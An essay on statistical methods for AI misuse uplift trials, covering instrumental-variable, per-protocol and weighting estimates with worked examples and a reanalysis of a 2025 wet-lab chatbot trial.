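The exclusion restriction is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Suppose people in the AI arm feel lucky to be there, or the researchers give that arm an extra training session, and this raises never-takers' success rate by 5 points even though they never open the chatbot. Two more of the 40 never-takers succeed, so the arms differ by 24 − 13 = 11 points. The Wald ratio rises from 15 points to 11 / 0.6 = 18.3 points, which overstates the effect among compliers because it includes the never-takers' two extra successes.

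The error equals the direct effect multiplied by the ratio of never-takers to compliers, or 5 × 40/60 = 3.3 points. If there were 80 never-takers and 20 compliers, the same 5-point effect would add 20 points to the estimate. Low take-up therefore creates the need for a correction and also makes that correction more sensitive to any direct effect.

The estimate can also be too low, which would be the more dangerous error in a misuse trial. Control participants who want to prove that they can manage without a chatbot might work harder. If that raised their success rate from 13% to 15%, the estimate would fall to 7 / 0.6 = 11.7 points.

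*Principles and Guidelines* warns that access to AI may increase motivation, and it advises against bundling the AI with additional training or a better interface. But the exclusion restriction can still hold if the training helps only through use of the AI. A lesson on writing good prompts, for example, is useless to someone who never opens the chatbot. A lesson that also covers how to plan an experiment would violate the restriction, because it would help never-takers too.

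In a trial of ordinary office work, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and write an email about it, with or without a chatbot. Only the AI arm received a tutorial on the chatbot, which could have affected performance even among people who didn't use the chatbot on the task. In that arm, 94% of people interacted with it during the tutorial and 84% used it on the task, so at least 10% had tried it but were counted as non-users. The practice exercise was short, simple and unrelated to the task, so it probably had no direct effect on performance. A longer tutorial with material about the task would be more likely to have one.

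The restriction can also fail for always-takers. Jones (2015), in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, argues that it is likely to fail for always-takers and never-takers in some common settings. In an uplift trial, an always-taker might secretly use a free chatbot if assigned to the control arm, but could openly use the study's more capable model if assigned to the AI arm. The records would show "used AI" in both cases. If always-takers in the contaminated trial succeeded 40% of the time with the study's model and 30% with the free one, the AI arm would have one more success and the estimate would rise from 16 to 18 points.

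Since data cannot confirm the restriction, researchers can calculate how large a violation would overturn their conclusion. In the invented trial, a direct effect of 9 points on everyone in the AI arm would account for the whole difference between the arms. If only never-takers were affected, the effect would have to be 22.5 points (9 / 0.4), which would more than triple their success rate. A reader may find the 22.5-point effect implausible but still worry about the 9-point one. *Breakdown Analysis for Instrumental Variables with Binary Outcomes* (2025) formalizes this approach for a different violation, in which assignment is not fully independent of how people would have done anyway.

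### When the definition of use is too narrow

A researcher can also break the exclusion restriction by defining "user" too narrowly. Suppose that all 60 users in the invented trial gained 15 points from the AI, but the researchers count only the 30 heavy users. The ITT effect is still 9 points, so the estimate doubles from 15 points to 9 / 0.3 = 30 points.

The error arises because the numerator still includes light users' extra successes, but the denominator no longer counts light users as people whose behaviour changed. The calculation therefore attributes everybody's gains to the 30 heavy users. Assignment now also affects success through light use, which the researchers' definition of "use" excludes.

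Economists have studied this problem mainly in research on schooling. Angrist and Imbens showed that turning a treatment with many levels into a yes-or-no variable tends to overestimate the average effect of each additional level, though the sign remains correct. In *Instrument-based estimation with binarised treatments*, Andresen and Huber (2021) state that this simplification violates the exclusion restriction when assignment changes the amount of treatment at levels other than the threshold and those changes affect the outcome. Both conditions are likely to hold for chatbots, since a participant who asks ten good questions may get most of the available help.

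Marshall (2016), in *Coarsening Bias*, gives a formula that shows exactly what goes wrong. For three levels of use (none, light and heavy), it reads

estimate = (p₁ × β₁ + p₂ × β₂) / p₂.

Here p₁ is the share of people whom assignment moves from no use to at least light use, and p₂ is the share it moves to heavy use. β₁ is the gain from starting light use, and β₂ is the further gain from heavy use. In the example, p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.3, β₁ is 15 points and β₂ is zero, so the estimate is (0.6 × 15 + 0) / 0.3 = 30 points. This matches neither the effect of heavy use compared with no use, which is 15 points, nor its effect compared with light use, which is zero.

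It would be correct if light use did nothing and heavy users gained 30 points each. Both scenarios produce the same 9-point difference between the arms, so we cannot use the Wald ratio to tell them apart.

Marshall found a large error of this kind in real data. In 1947, Britain raised the school-leaving age from 14 to 15, which increased schooling by an average of 0.61 years and the share of pupils completing high school by 15 percentage points. When Marshall measured schooling in years, he estimated that each additional year made people affected by the reform 11 points more likely to vote Conservative later in life. The estimated effect rose to 46 points when he coded schooling as completing high school or not. He concludes that the yes-or-no coding exaggerated the effect by a factor of three, because the reform also kept many pupils in school longer who still didn't complete high school.

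An overly broad definition does less damage. Suppose that 20 of the 40 never-takers had sent the chatbot one pointless question, which did not help them. Under the rule "at least one query", they count as users:

| Definition of use | Users in AI arm | Estimate | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one query, including 20 people who sent a pointless one | 80 | 11.25 points | The average gain among 80 people, 20 of whom gained nothing |
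| Any use that could have helped | 60 | 15 points | The average gain among people who got help |
| Heavy use only | 30 | 30 points | No group in the trial |

The estimate of 11.25 points is a correct average for a less interesting group. *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2020) stresses that the compliers are different people under each definition. A reported CACE therefore means little without the rule for counting use. A low threshold is safer for the main estimate. The 80%-of-tasks rule in *Principles and Guidelines* would be a bad choice if people who used the AI on half of their tasks also benefited. Researchers should also fix the threshold before they see the results, because moving it can double the estimate from the same data.

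Another remedy is to measure the amount of use instead of choosing a threshold. Suppose the 30 light users sent 100 messages each and the 30 heavy users sent 500. The AI arm then averages 180 messages per person, and the ratio becomes 9 / 180 = 0.05 points per message. Marshall recommends this approach because it avoids the bias and gives a weighted average of the effects of additional messages. Extrapolating from that average is risky, though. If the first 100 messages produced the whole 15-point gain, a reader who multiplied 0.05 by 500 would predict a 25-point gain for heavy users, 10 points too high. Marshall suggests that the ITT effect may be more informative when the effect of additional messages is this uneven.

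### Errors in recording who used the AI

Even with a sensible definition of use, errors in the records can bias the estimate. Jiang and Ding show that random errors in recording use push the IV estimate away from zero, while random errors in recording the outcome push it toward zero. If a faulty log missed 20 of the 60 users in the invented trial, measured take-up would be 40% and the estimate would rise to 22.5 points.

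In uplift trials, errors in recording AI use probably differ between the arms, because researchers can log every message in the AI arm but often depend on participants' admissions in the control arm. Haider, an economist at Michigan State University, finds that the usual assumption of equal error rates is wrong in routine applications. If the ten always-takers in the contaminated trial all denied using AI, the difference in take-up would appear to be 60 points instead of 50, and the estimate would fall from 16 points to 13.3, understating the effect. Missed use in the AI arm would instead shrink the apparent difference and exaggerate the effect. Tommasi and Zhang (2022), in *Identifying Program Benefits When Participation Is Misreported*, warn that the resulting bias can be severe and propose a method to correct it.

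Cruces and colleagues made an unusual effort to detect contamination. They told participants not to leave the page, recorded whether they did, and saved each draft answer every minute. Six percent of control participants left direct evidence of AI use, such as text pasted from a chatbot conversation. Another 7% left the page and then added as much text at once as people using the chatbot did. Counting both groups as AI users gives 13% take-up in the control arm, compared with 84% in the AI arm, so an IV analysis would multiply the ITT effect by 1 / (0.84 − 0.13) = 1.41. Counting only the 6% with direct evidence would reduce the multiplier to 1.28. If every control participant who left the page (31%) had used AI, it would be 1.89.

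They report the ITT effect as their main result because they wanted to know the effect of access. They add that using assignment as an instrument would not change their qualitative conclusions, because the difference in take-up was almost the same in the two education groups they compared (70 and 71 percentage points). Dividing the ITT effects by these differences would raise the AI's effect from 1.24 to about 1.8 standard deviations in the less educated group and from 0.83 to about 1.2 in the more educated group, so less educated participants would still gain more.

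### When the arms barely differ in take-up

Economists call the effect of assignment on take-up the first stage. *An introduction to flexible methods for policy evaluation* (2019) derives the IV estimate as the ITT effect divided by the first stage. An instrument is weak when the first stage is small compared with its uncertainty.

Suppose that only ten of the 100 people in the AI arm were compliers and the other 90 were never-takers, with the same success rates as before. The expected success rates would be 12% in the AI arm and 10.5% in the control arm. The Wald ratio would still be 1.5 / 0.1 = 15 points, but its interval would run from about −73 to 103 points, even though no effect on a success rate can exceed 100 points. By a common rule of thumb, an instrument is acceptable if the first stage, divided by its standard error and squared, exceeds 10. The result here would be about 11, so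 the instrument would pass. The test gives some protection against misleading intervals, but an instrument can pass and still produce an interval too wide to be useful.

Heavy contamination can make the instrument even weaker. If take-up were 60% in the AI arm and 50% in the control arm, the difference would again be 10 points, but its standard error would be 7 points. The true difference could easily be zero, so researchers could no longer treat it as known and divide both ends of the ITT interval by it.

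The Anderson–Rubin interval is safer because it avoids the division. For each possible effect, the researchers subtract that effect from the outcome of everyone who used the AI, then test whether the arms still differ. The interval contains every effect for which the test finds no difference. In the invented trial, it runs from −2.5 to 32.2 points, nearly the same as with the simple method. If take-up were 60% in one arm and 50% in the other, with success rates of 22% and 20.5%, the interval would contain every possible effect, and the researchers would have to report that the trial provides almost no information about the effect of use.

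Weak instruments also magnify the bias from violations of the exclusion restriction. If assignment raised everyone's chance of success by 1 percentage point by improving morale, the estimate would be 1.7 points too high when the difference in take-up is 60 points, and 10 points too high when it is 10 points.

### Success rates and risk ratios among compliers

To interpret a 15-point gain, researchers need to know how often compliers succeed without AI. Going from 1% to 16% would make a nearly impossible task feasible, while going from 60% to 75% would not.

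They can work it out by subtraction. In the AI arm, the 40 non-users are all never-takers, and four of them succeeded. Because of randomization, the control arm should also contain about 40 never-takers, and under the exclusion restriction about four of them should succeed. That leaves 13 − 4 = 9 successes among the 60 compliers in the control arm, or 15%. In the AI arm, 18 of the 60 compliers succeeded, or 30%, so the risk ratio among compliers is 2.

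With contamination, the always-takers' successes also have to be subtracted in both arms. In the trial with ten always-takers per arm, three of the control arm's 14 successes came from people who used AI. About four of the other 11 came from never-takers, which leaves about seven among the 50 compliers, or 14%. In the AI arm, users had 18 successes, and subtracting three for the always-takers leaves 15 among the 50 compliers, or 30%.

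These calculations also provide a limited check on the assumptions. In *Testing instrument validity for LATE identification based on inequality moment constraints*, Huber and Mellace derive four constraints that the data must satisfy if the assumptions hold. In the invented trial, the control arm had only 13 successes, so at most 13 of its 40 never-takers (32.5%) can have succeeded. If 16 of the 40 non-users in the AI arm had succeeded, subtracting 16 from 13 would give compliers a negative number of successes, and researchers would know that an assumption had failed or that chance had played a large part. But the check would miss the 5-point morale effect described earlier. Six non-users would have succeeded instead of four, and researchers would calculate a plausible success rate without AI of 11.7% for compliers.

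Dividing the risk ratio between the two arms by take-up does not give the risk ratio among compliers. Here the ratio between the arms is 22 / 13 = 1.69, and dividing it by 0.6 gives 2.82, well above the true value of 2. The method would also show an effect where there is none. If both arms had the same success rate, the ratio would be 1, and dividing by 0.6 would turn it into 1.67. Dividing only the excess over 1 fixes that problem but still gives the wrong answer, 2.15.

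No formula based on take-up alone can work, because the dilution of a ratio also depends on how often never-takers succeed. The table keeps take-up at 60% and compliers' success rates at 30% and 15%, and changes only the never-takers:

| Never-takers' success rate | Successes in AI arm | Successes in control arm | Risk ratio between arms | Risk ratio among compliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 9 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
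| 10% | 22 | 13 | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 30 | 21 | 1.43 | 2.00 |

The ITT difference is 9 points in every row. The ratio of the two arms' success rates is not diluted if never-takers never succeed, which could happen on a hard laboratory task if the people who ignore the chatbot have also largely given up on the task. Researchers who want a risk ratio for compliers should estimate compliers' success rate in each arm and divide the treatment rate by the control rate.

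The result may be very imprecise, because the success rate without AI comes from subtracting one small count from another. In the invented trial, an approximate 95% interval for the risk ratio among compliers runs from 0.8 to 5.1, compared with 0.9 to 3.2 for the ratio between the arms. Results this imprecise cannot distinguish a doubling from a fivefold increase, which would be a far more serious finding.

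## The case for analysing only those who followed the protocol

A determined attacker with access to a useful chatbot would presumably use it. If a volunteer in the AI arm never opens the chatbot and then fails the task, the failure seems to be weak evidence about how dangerous the chatbot is, so researchers may want to leave that person out. A per-protocol analysis does this by comparing only participants who followed their assigned condition.

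Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, warn that a diluted ITT effect is misleading in medical trials that look for harm. Misuse trials also look for harm.

Researchers who analyse only those who followed the protocol want to estimate what statisticians call the per-protocol effect. *On the distinction between the per-protocol effect...* (Dahabreh, Ung and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the effect of being assigned a treatment and then following that assignment. In an uplift trial, it would be the difference in success if everyone in the AI arm used the chatbot and nobody in the control arm did. Because the definition includes assignment, the effect would include any boost to morale from being assigned to the AI arm. A per-protocol analysis is one way to estimate this effect, but a naive one often gets it wrong. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán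 describes per-protocol effects as necessary and naive per-protocol analyses as dangerous.

### Two ways to compare users with non-users

In the invented trial, a per-protocol analysis includes the 60 people in the AI arm who used the AI, 18 of whom succeeded, and all 100 control participants, 13 of whom succeeded. The estimated uplift is 30% − 13% = 17 percentage points.

An as-treated analysis ignores assignment and compares everyone who used the AI with everyone who did not. The 40 non-users in the AI arm are grouped with the control participants, which gives 4 + 13 = 17 successes among 140 people, or 12.1%. The success rate among users was 30%, so the estimate is 30% − 12.1% = 17.9 percentage points. Medical researchers use this comparison less often than the per-protocol one, according to *Statistical Methods for Adjusting Estimates of Treatment Effectiveness for Patient Nonadherence*.

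Both estimates exceed the true 15-point effect among compliers because never-takers, who are less successful, lower the success rate of only the comparison group. Never-takers make up 40% of the comparison group in the per-protocol analysis and 57% (80 of the 140 non-users) in the as-treated analysis.

The per-protocol estimate also looks more certain than it is. Its 95% interval runs from about 3.7 to 30.3 points and excludes zero, while the ITT and instrumental-variable intervals include it. So a researcher could turn a non-significant result into a significant one by dropping 40 people. The interval accounts for chance, but not for any differences between the 60 users and the control arm to begin with.

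Cole, Edwards and colleagues (2023) state in *Reducing Bias in Estimates of Per Protocol Treatment Effects* that excluding participants who departed from the protocol is valid only if the departures are completely random within each arm. Researchers often exclude these participants whether or not this condition holds.

It is not obvious which participants to exclude. Zhang and colleagues encouraged their AI arm to use the models, while Hong and colleagues let theirs use the models as they wished. A participant who ignores the chatbot under these terms has broken no rule, so a strict per-protocol analysis would keep them. Hong and colleagues based their per-protocol set mainly on attendance.

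### When the people who skip the AI are better at the task

*Why intention-to-treat matters* gives the usual medical warning that a per-protocol analysis can overestimate how well a treatment works. In an uplift trial, such an analysis can just as easily underestimate the uplift.

Suppose that the never-takers are skilled people who think they don't need a chatbot, and that their success rate is 30% in both arms instead of 10%, with everything else unchanged. The AI arm now has 18 + 12 = 30 successes and the control arm has 9 + 12 = 21. The ITT effect and the instrumental-variable estimate stay at 9 points and 9 / 0.6 = 15 points. But the per-protocol estimate falls to 30% − 21% = 9 points, and the as-treated estimate falls to 6.4 points because 33 of the 140 non-users (23.6%) succeeded.

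| Never-takers' success rate | ITT | Instrumental variable | Per-protocol | As-treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the invented trial) | 9 | 15 | 17 | 17.9 |
| 15% (same as compliers without AI) | 9 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 30% | 9 | 15 | 9 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 9 | 15 | 1 | −5 |

In the last row, the as-treated analysis suggests that the AI makes people worse at the task, when it actually doubles compliers' chance of success. The per-protocol column follows from

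per-protocol estimate = effect among compliers + share of never-takers × (compliers' success rate without AI − never-takers' success rate).

For the invented trial, this is 15 + 0.4 × (15 − 10) = 17 points. The estimate is right only if never-takers and compliers would do equally well without the AI.

Removing non-users does not always raise the apparent uplift, so a developer cannot safely treat a per-protocol estimate as a cautious upper limit. In the table, the per-protocol estimate is no higher than the ITT estimate when never-takers succeed 30% of the time, and it is close to zero when they succeed 50% of the time.

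The direction of the error is hard to predict because the same trial could include people whose behaviour biases the result in opposite directions. An able participant may find the chatbot slow and rely on published protocols, while a struggling one opens it after every failed experiment. Both habits make chatbot users look weak and hide uplift. But a diligent participant may ask the chatbot more questions and also repeat more experiments, while someone who has given up does neither. That makes users look strong and exaggerates uplift.

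If there is no contamination and the exclusion restriction holds, researchers can work out the direction of the bias afterwards by comparing the non-users in the AI arm with the whole control arm. In the invented trial, the non-users did worse (10% against 13%), so the per-protocol estimate is too high. In the version with skilled never-takers, they did better (30% against 21%), so the estimate is too low. However, the same assumptions would let researchers calculate the instrumental-variable estimate, which doesn't have this bias.

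A per-protocol analysis can also find an effect where there is none. If the AI were useless, compliers would succeed 15% of the time in both arms. The per-protocol estimate would then be an uplift of 2 points (15 − 13) in the invented trial and a loss of 6 points (15 − 21) with skilled never-takers. The ITT estimate would be zero in both cases, as long as assignment did not change behaviour in some other way. Hernán pointed out in a talk, summarized by the website Rethinking Clinical Trials, that trials can't guarantee this if they can't hide assignment from participants.

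### The Coronary Drug Project

The best-known example of this problem is a trial in which the treatment did not work. Starting in 1966, the Coronary Drug Project recruited American men who had survived a heart attack and tested several drugs against a placebo. One was clofibrate, which was meant to improve blood fat levels. After five years, 20.0% of the men assigned clofibrate had died, compared with 20.9% of those assigned the placebo.

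About a third of each group had taken less than 80% of their pills. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* recounts that the investigators and others wondered whether the ITT result had hidden a benefit among men who took clofibrate as intended. In 1980 the investigators compared men who took their pills faithfully with men who did not:

| Assigned treatment | Five-year mortality, took at least 80% of pills | Five-year mortality, took less | Difference |
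|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 9.6 points |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 13.1 points |

The gap in deaths between men who took their pills and men who didn't was even larger on placebo than on clofibrate. A placebo cannot prevent death from heart disease, so the men who took their pills must have differed from the others in some way that affected their survival. The first row therefore doesn't show that clofibrate saved lives. The investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, such as age, smoking and blood pressure, but the placebo gap shrank only to 9.4 points.

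Other studies show the same pattern. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, a commentary by the trial specialist Curt Furberg, describes an aspirin trial in which 5.1% of the people who took their placebo faithfully died, compared with 22.0% of those who did not. It also reports a meta-analysis in which faithful placebo-taking was associated with about half the odds of death (odds ratio 0.56). *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* mentions a study that linked faithful placebo-taking to fewer car and workplace accidents. People who take pills as instructed are probably more careful in general, and sickness may also stop some people from taking their pills.

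Comparing the faithful pill-takers in both groups would have given the right answer about clofibrate, with death rates of 15.0% and 15.1%, because similar kinds of men took their pills in each group. An uplift trial cannot make this comparison. As Zhang and colleagues note, there is no placebo for a language model, so control participants have nothing to use or ignore. A per-protocol analysis of an uplift trial is like comparing the faithful clofibrate-takers with the entire placebo group, where the death rates were 15.0% and 20.9%. Clofibrate would then appear to prevent more than a quarter of deaths.

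### Weighting the people who used the AI

For decades, many trialists took the 1980 result as proof that no adjustment could make a per-protocol analysis valid. Statisticians have since developed better methods, and *Per-Protocol Analyses of Pragmatic Trials* (Hernán and Robins, 2017) covered the subject in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One of these methods, inverse-probability weighting, keeps only the people who followed the protocol but gives more weight to those who resemble the people it leaves out.

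Suppose another uplift trial has 100 people in each arm, and a test before randomization shows that 50 in each arm are skilled and 50 are unskilled. Without AI, skilled people succeed 30% of the time and unskilled people 10%. With AI, the rates are 50% and 20%. The control arm uses no AI, so it has 15 + 5 = 20 successes. In the AI arm, 20 of the skilled people and 40 of the unskilled people use the AI.

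| AI arm | People | Users | Successes among users | Chance of use | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 50 | 20 | 10 | 40% | 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 | 25 |
| Unskilled | 50 | 40 | 8 | 80% | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 10 |
| Everyone | 100 | 60 | 18 | | | 35 |

The simple per-protocol estimate is 18/60 − 20/100 = 10 points. It is too low because two thirds of the users are unskilled, compared with half of the control arm. Weighting corrects this by counting each skilled user as 2.5 skilled people and each unskilled user as 1.25 unskilled people, so that the 60 users represent all 100 people in the arm. The weighted number of successes is 35, and the estimate rises to 35% − 20% = 15 points. This equals the true average effect of everyone using the AI, because half the people gain 20 points and half gain 10.

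The instrumental-variable estimate for the same trial is 13.3 points. The 40 non-users in the AI arm had 10 successes, so the arm had 28 in total, and (28% − 20%) / 0.6 = 13.3 points. This estimate is also correct, but it applies only to people who would use the AI if assigned it, most of whom are unskilled and gain less. The weighted estimate applies to everyone, including people who showed no interest in the chatbot.

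To reach that broader conclusion, researchers have to assume that they measured every important cause of both use and success. In the example, skilled users and skilled non-users must be equally good at the task. If the skilled users were also more motivated, and nobody measured motivation, the estimate of the AI's effect would include the effect of their motivation. Suppose that the researchers in the original invented trial had recorded only age, and that 60% of people at every age used the AI. Everyone would get the same weight, 1 / 0.6, so the estimate would stay at 17 points.

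Murray and Hernán describe a Norwegian trial of bowel cancer screening in which people who refused the examination had a higher death rate than those who accepted it, even after adjustment for several factors. The researchers had no data on smoking, which might have explained some of the difference.

Weighting also works only if some people of every kind use the AI. If only two of the 50 skilled people had used it, each would have stood for 25 people, and a single success would have moved the estimate by 25 points. If none had used it, nobody could have represented the skilled people in the estimate.

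### Causes that change during the trial

Participants' skill before the trial is relatively easy to adjust for because its recorded value stays fixed. Their reasons for using a chatbot, however, change during an eight-week laboratory trial. A participant whose cells die in week two may turn to the AI in week three, and is also less likely to finish. Researchers need to adjust for the cell death because it affects both later AI use and the final outcome.

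Ordinary regression is a poor tool for this, because using the chatbot in week one may have affected whether the cells died in week two. Suppose the chatbot's main benefit is to keep cells alive at that stage. Comparing only the users and non-users whose cells survived would miss that benefit, because it leaves out the non-users whose cells the chatbot would have saved. The epidemiologist Eleanor Murray warns that regression, stratification and matching can all introduce bias when researchers use them to adjust for events after randomization.

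Weighting avoids this by working one period at a time. For each week, the researchers estimate how likely a person with that history was to keep following the protocol, and they multiply the probabilities together. If someone had an 80% chance of using the AI in week one and, given what happened next, a 50% chance in week two, their chance of using it in both was 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and their weight would be 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. The dead cells affect the weight, but the researchers do not hold them constant when comparing outcomes, so the comparison still includes any benefit from keeping the cells alive.

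Murray and Hernán tested the approach on the placebo arm of the Coronary Drug Project, where taking the pills presumably had no effect on mortality. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) repeats the test with a method that accounts for when each man died and compares constant adherence with none. The table gives the mortality gap, in percentage points, between men who took their placebo faithfully and men who did not, with 95% intervals for the reanalyses.

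| Analysis | No adjustment | Adjusted for characteristics at the start | Also adjusted for changes during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 13.1 | 9.4 | No method available |
| 2016 | 11.0 (6.5 to 15.6) | 7.0 (2.7 to 11.2) | 2.5 (−2.1 to 7.0) |
| 2018, main analysis | 9.6 (−7.0 to 28.9) | 1.5 (−11.0 to 16.4) | 0.01 (−12.2 to 13.2) |

These results are evidence against the claim that adjustment is hopeless, but they are weaker evidence that it works. The 2018 estimate is almost zero, but its interval is about 25 points wide and includes the 9.4-point gap from 1980. The 2016 estimate also depends on how the analysts treated missed visits. The 1980 analysis counted a missed visit as taking no pills, even though men close to death were more likely to miss visits. Murray and Hernán instead carried forward each man's last recorded adherence and dropped men who missed three visits in a row.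 When they kept the 1980 rule, a 7.6-point gap remained even after full adjustment.

Similarly, if researchers in an uplift trial count every week of absence as a week without AI, people who are about to give up will appear as non-users, and the AI will seem more helpful than it is.

Uplift researchers have better records than most drug trialists. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues stressed that uplift studies produce unusually rich logs of how participants interact with the AI. Hong and colleagues also measured nonverbal reasoning and earlier biology experience, recorded attempts and intermediate milestones, and surveyed participants about effort and frustration. These include many of the measurements that weighting would need. But Hong and colleagues' AI arm had 77 people, and only four of them completed the core sequence of tasks. The placebo arm of the Coronary Drug Project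 had 2,787 men and still produced very wide intervals. In a trial as small as Hong and colleagues', a weighted estimate would mostly reflect which of the four happened to have large weights.

Instrumental variables seem better suited to small samples because they do not require researchers to measure why people used the AI. However, Murray and Hernán argue that the method needs extreme assumptions when people have to keep up a treatment over time, and that it is even more questionable when participants know their assignment and might get the treatment in any arm. A long uplift trial meets both conditions. If a trial is large enough for both methods, it makes sense to report both, since they can fail for different reasons. Their estimates could also differ when neither method has failed, as with the 13.3 and 15 points in the worked example.

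### Heavy use and success within the AI arm

Researchers often look for a dose-response relationship, in which participants who use the AI more succeed more often. This comparison includes only the AI arm, but participants choose how much to use the AI, so it has the same selection problem as a per-protocol analysis.

Suppose the invented trial's 60 users are split evenly into light and heavy users, and that light use adds 10 percentage points to a person's chance of success and heavy use adds 20. Suppose also that struggling people use the chatbot more, so without it 20% of the light users would have succeeded and 10% of the heavy users. With it, 30% of each group succeed. The researchers would find no relationship between use and success, even though heavy use helped twice as much as light use.

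The opposite can happen if diligent people use the chatbot more. Suppose that any use adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success, however many messages a person sends. If the heavy users would have succeeded 25% of the time without AI and the light users 5%, their success rates with it would be 40% and 20%. On a chart, heavy use would appear to double the chance of success. In both examples, the 60 users have 18 successes and would have had nine without the AI, so the main results of the trial would be identical.

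Hong and colleagues looked for a dose-response relationship between chatbot use and success in their cell culture task. Each step up in their measure of token use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). For the number of images uploaded, the odds ratio was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). They take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, but the intervals are too wide to support much of a conclusion, and selection could have hidden a real effect. In their control arm, people with better nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at the same task. If those people also needed the chatbot less, light users would have had an advantage from the start.

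Adjusting for reasoning scores and earlier experience would help, and weighting could account for setbacks during the study. A more reliable test would randomly assign people to different amounts of use or encouragement, so that the amount did not depend on whether they were struggling.

### Removing control participants who used AI

Some researchers apply the per-protocol idea only to the control arm. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that they would monitor control participants and remove those who used AI, or offer an "amnesty" after the study. Under the amnesty, participants could admit to using AI without penalty, and the researchers could exclude their data. This seems harmless, since the control arm is supposed to show what people can do without AI.

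The contaminated version of the invented trial has ten always-takers in each arm. In that version, 22 people succeeded in the AI arm and 14 in the control arm, so the ITT effect is 8 points. Suppose that all ten always-takers in the control arm, three of whom succeeded, admit to using AI. Excluding them leaves 11 successes among 90 people in the control arm, or 12.2%, and raises the estimate from 8 to 9.8 points.

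The researchers presumably want to know the effect of access compared with a control arm that has no AI. Without AI, the ten always-takers would have had two successes, which would have brought the control arm's total to 13 and the measured effect to the correct 9 points. Keeping them in the analysis gives an estimate 1 point too low, and removing them gives one 0.8 points too high. The second estimate is too high because these ten people were better at the task than the others in the control arm, while their counterparts in the AI arm are still counted.

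Control participants might instead turn to a chatbot because they are failing. If the ten would all have failed without AI, a fully compliant control arm would have had 11 successes and the true uplift would be 11 points. Removing the ten would still give 9.8 points, which is now an underestimate. The observed data are the same in both cases, so researchers cannot tell which error they have made.

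Hong and colleagues excluded the four control participants who admitted to occasional AI use and found that none of their conclusions changed. The check was worth making because only five control participants completed the core sequence. Excluding the four could have moved the control arm's completion rate from 6.6% to anywhere between 1.4%, if all four had completed it, and 6.9%, if none had.

An amnesty is still a good idea because it helps researchers learn who used AI. They can keep everyone in the analysis and use the admissions to correct the take-up figures in an instrumental-variable estimate. They can also calculate upper and lower limits for the effect of access. If AI never turns a success into a failure, the ten people who used it would have had between zero and three successes without it. A control arm in which nobody used AI would have had between 11 and 14 successes, and the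 effect of access would be between 8 and 11 points, before allowing for chance.

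## Did underuse explain the 2025 wet-lab result?

Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial is the largest published test of whether chatbots help novices do hands-on biology, and its main result surprised many experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, the survey's forecast was that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence of tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

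The AI arm may have had useful chatbots but used them too little. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, raises a version of this idea in a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Righetti points out that such a trial measures what a model can do combined with participants' ability to use it, and that many participants may be slow to learn. An instrumental-variable (IV) estimate could correct for people ignoring the chatbots, but not for people using them and getting poor help.

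### How the researchers kept the arms apart

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and each could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus made up the core sequence, and the other two tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. The scientists who judged the results did not know which arm a sample came from.

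The 77 people in the AI arm could use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The developers' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous biology questions, were off, so they cannot explain the result. Participants also got new models as they came out, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the study ended.

Before randomization, all participants took the same four-hour course on using chatbots. This helps an IV analysis, because a course for the AI arm alone could have violated the exclusion restriction.

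For the 76 people in the control arm, firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read online forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. The two arms worked in separate spaces, which made spillover less likely. The researchers could not control what people did at home, though they banned both arms from studying for the tasks outside sessions.

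According to the appendix, two of the four control participants who admitted to using AI had used it once and two occasionally, meaning in no more than a quarter of sessions. Another 65 said they never had, and seven gave no answer. The admitted rate is therefore 4 of the 69 who answered, or 5.8%. Even if the seven who gave no answer had all used AI, the rate would have been only 11 of 76, or 14.5%.

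### A per-protocol result that does not isolate AI users

Hong and colleagues analysed all participants in the arms to which they were randomized, and also reported a per-protocol analysis of 128 people, 64 in each arm. The table gives both analyses for the core sequence and for growing cells, the task on which the AI arm had its largest lead.

| Outcome and group | AI arm | Control arm | Difference in points (95% interval) | P value (one-sided) |
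|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, everyone | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.759 |
| Core sequence, per-protocol | 4 of 64 (6.3%) | 5 of 64 (7.8%) | −1.6 (−11.5 to 8.2) | 0.754 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, per-protocol | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 (1.5 to 31.8) | 0.025 |

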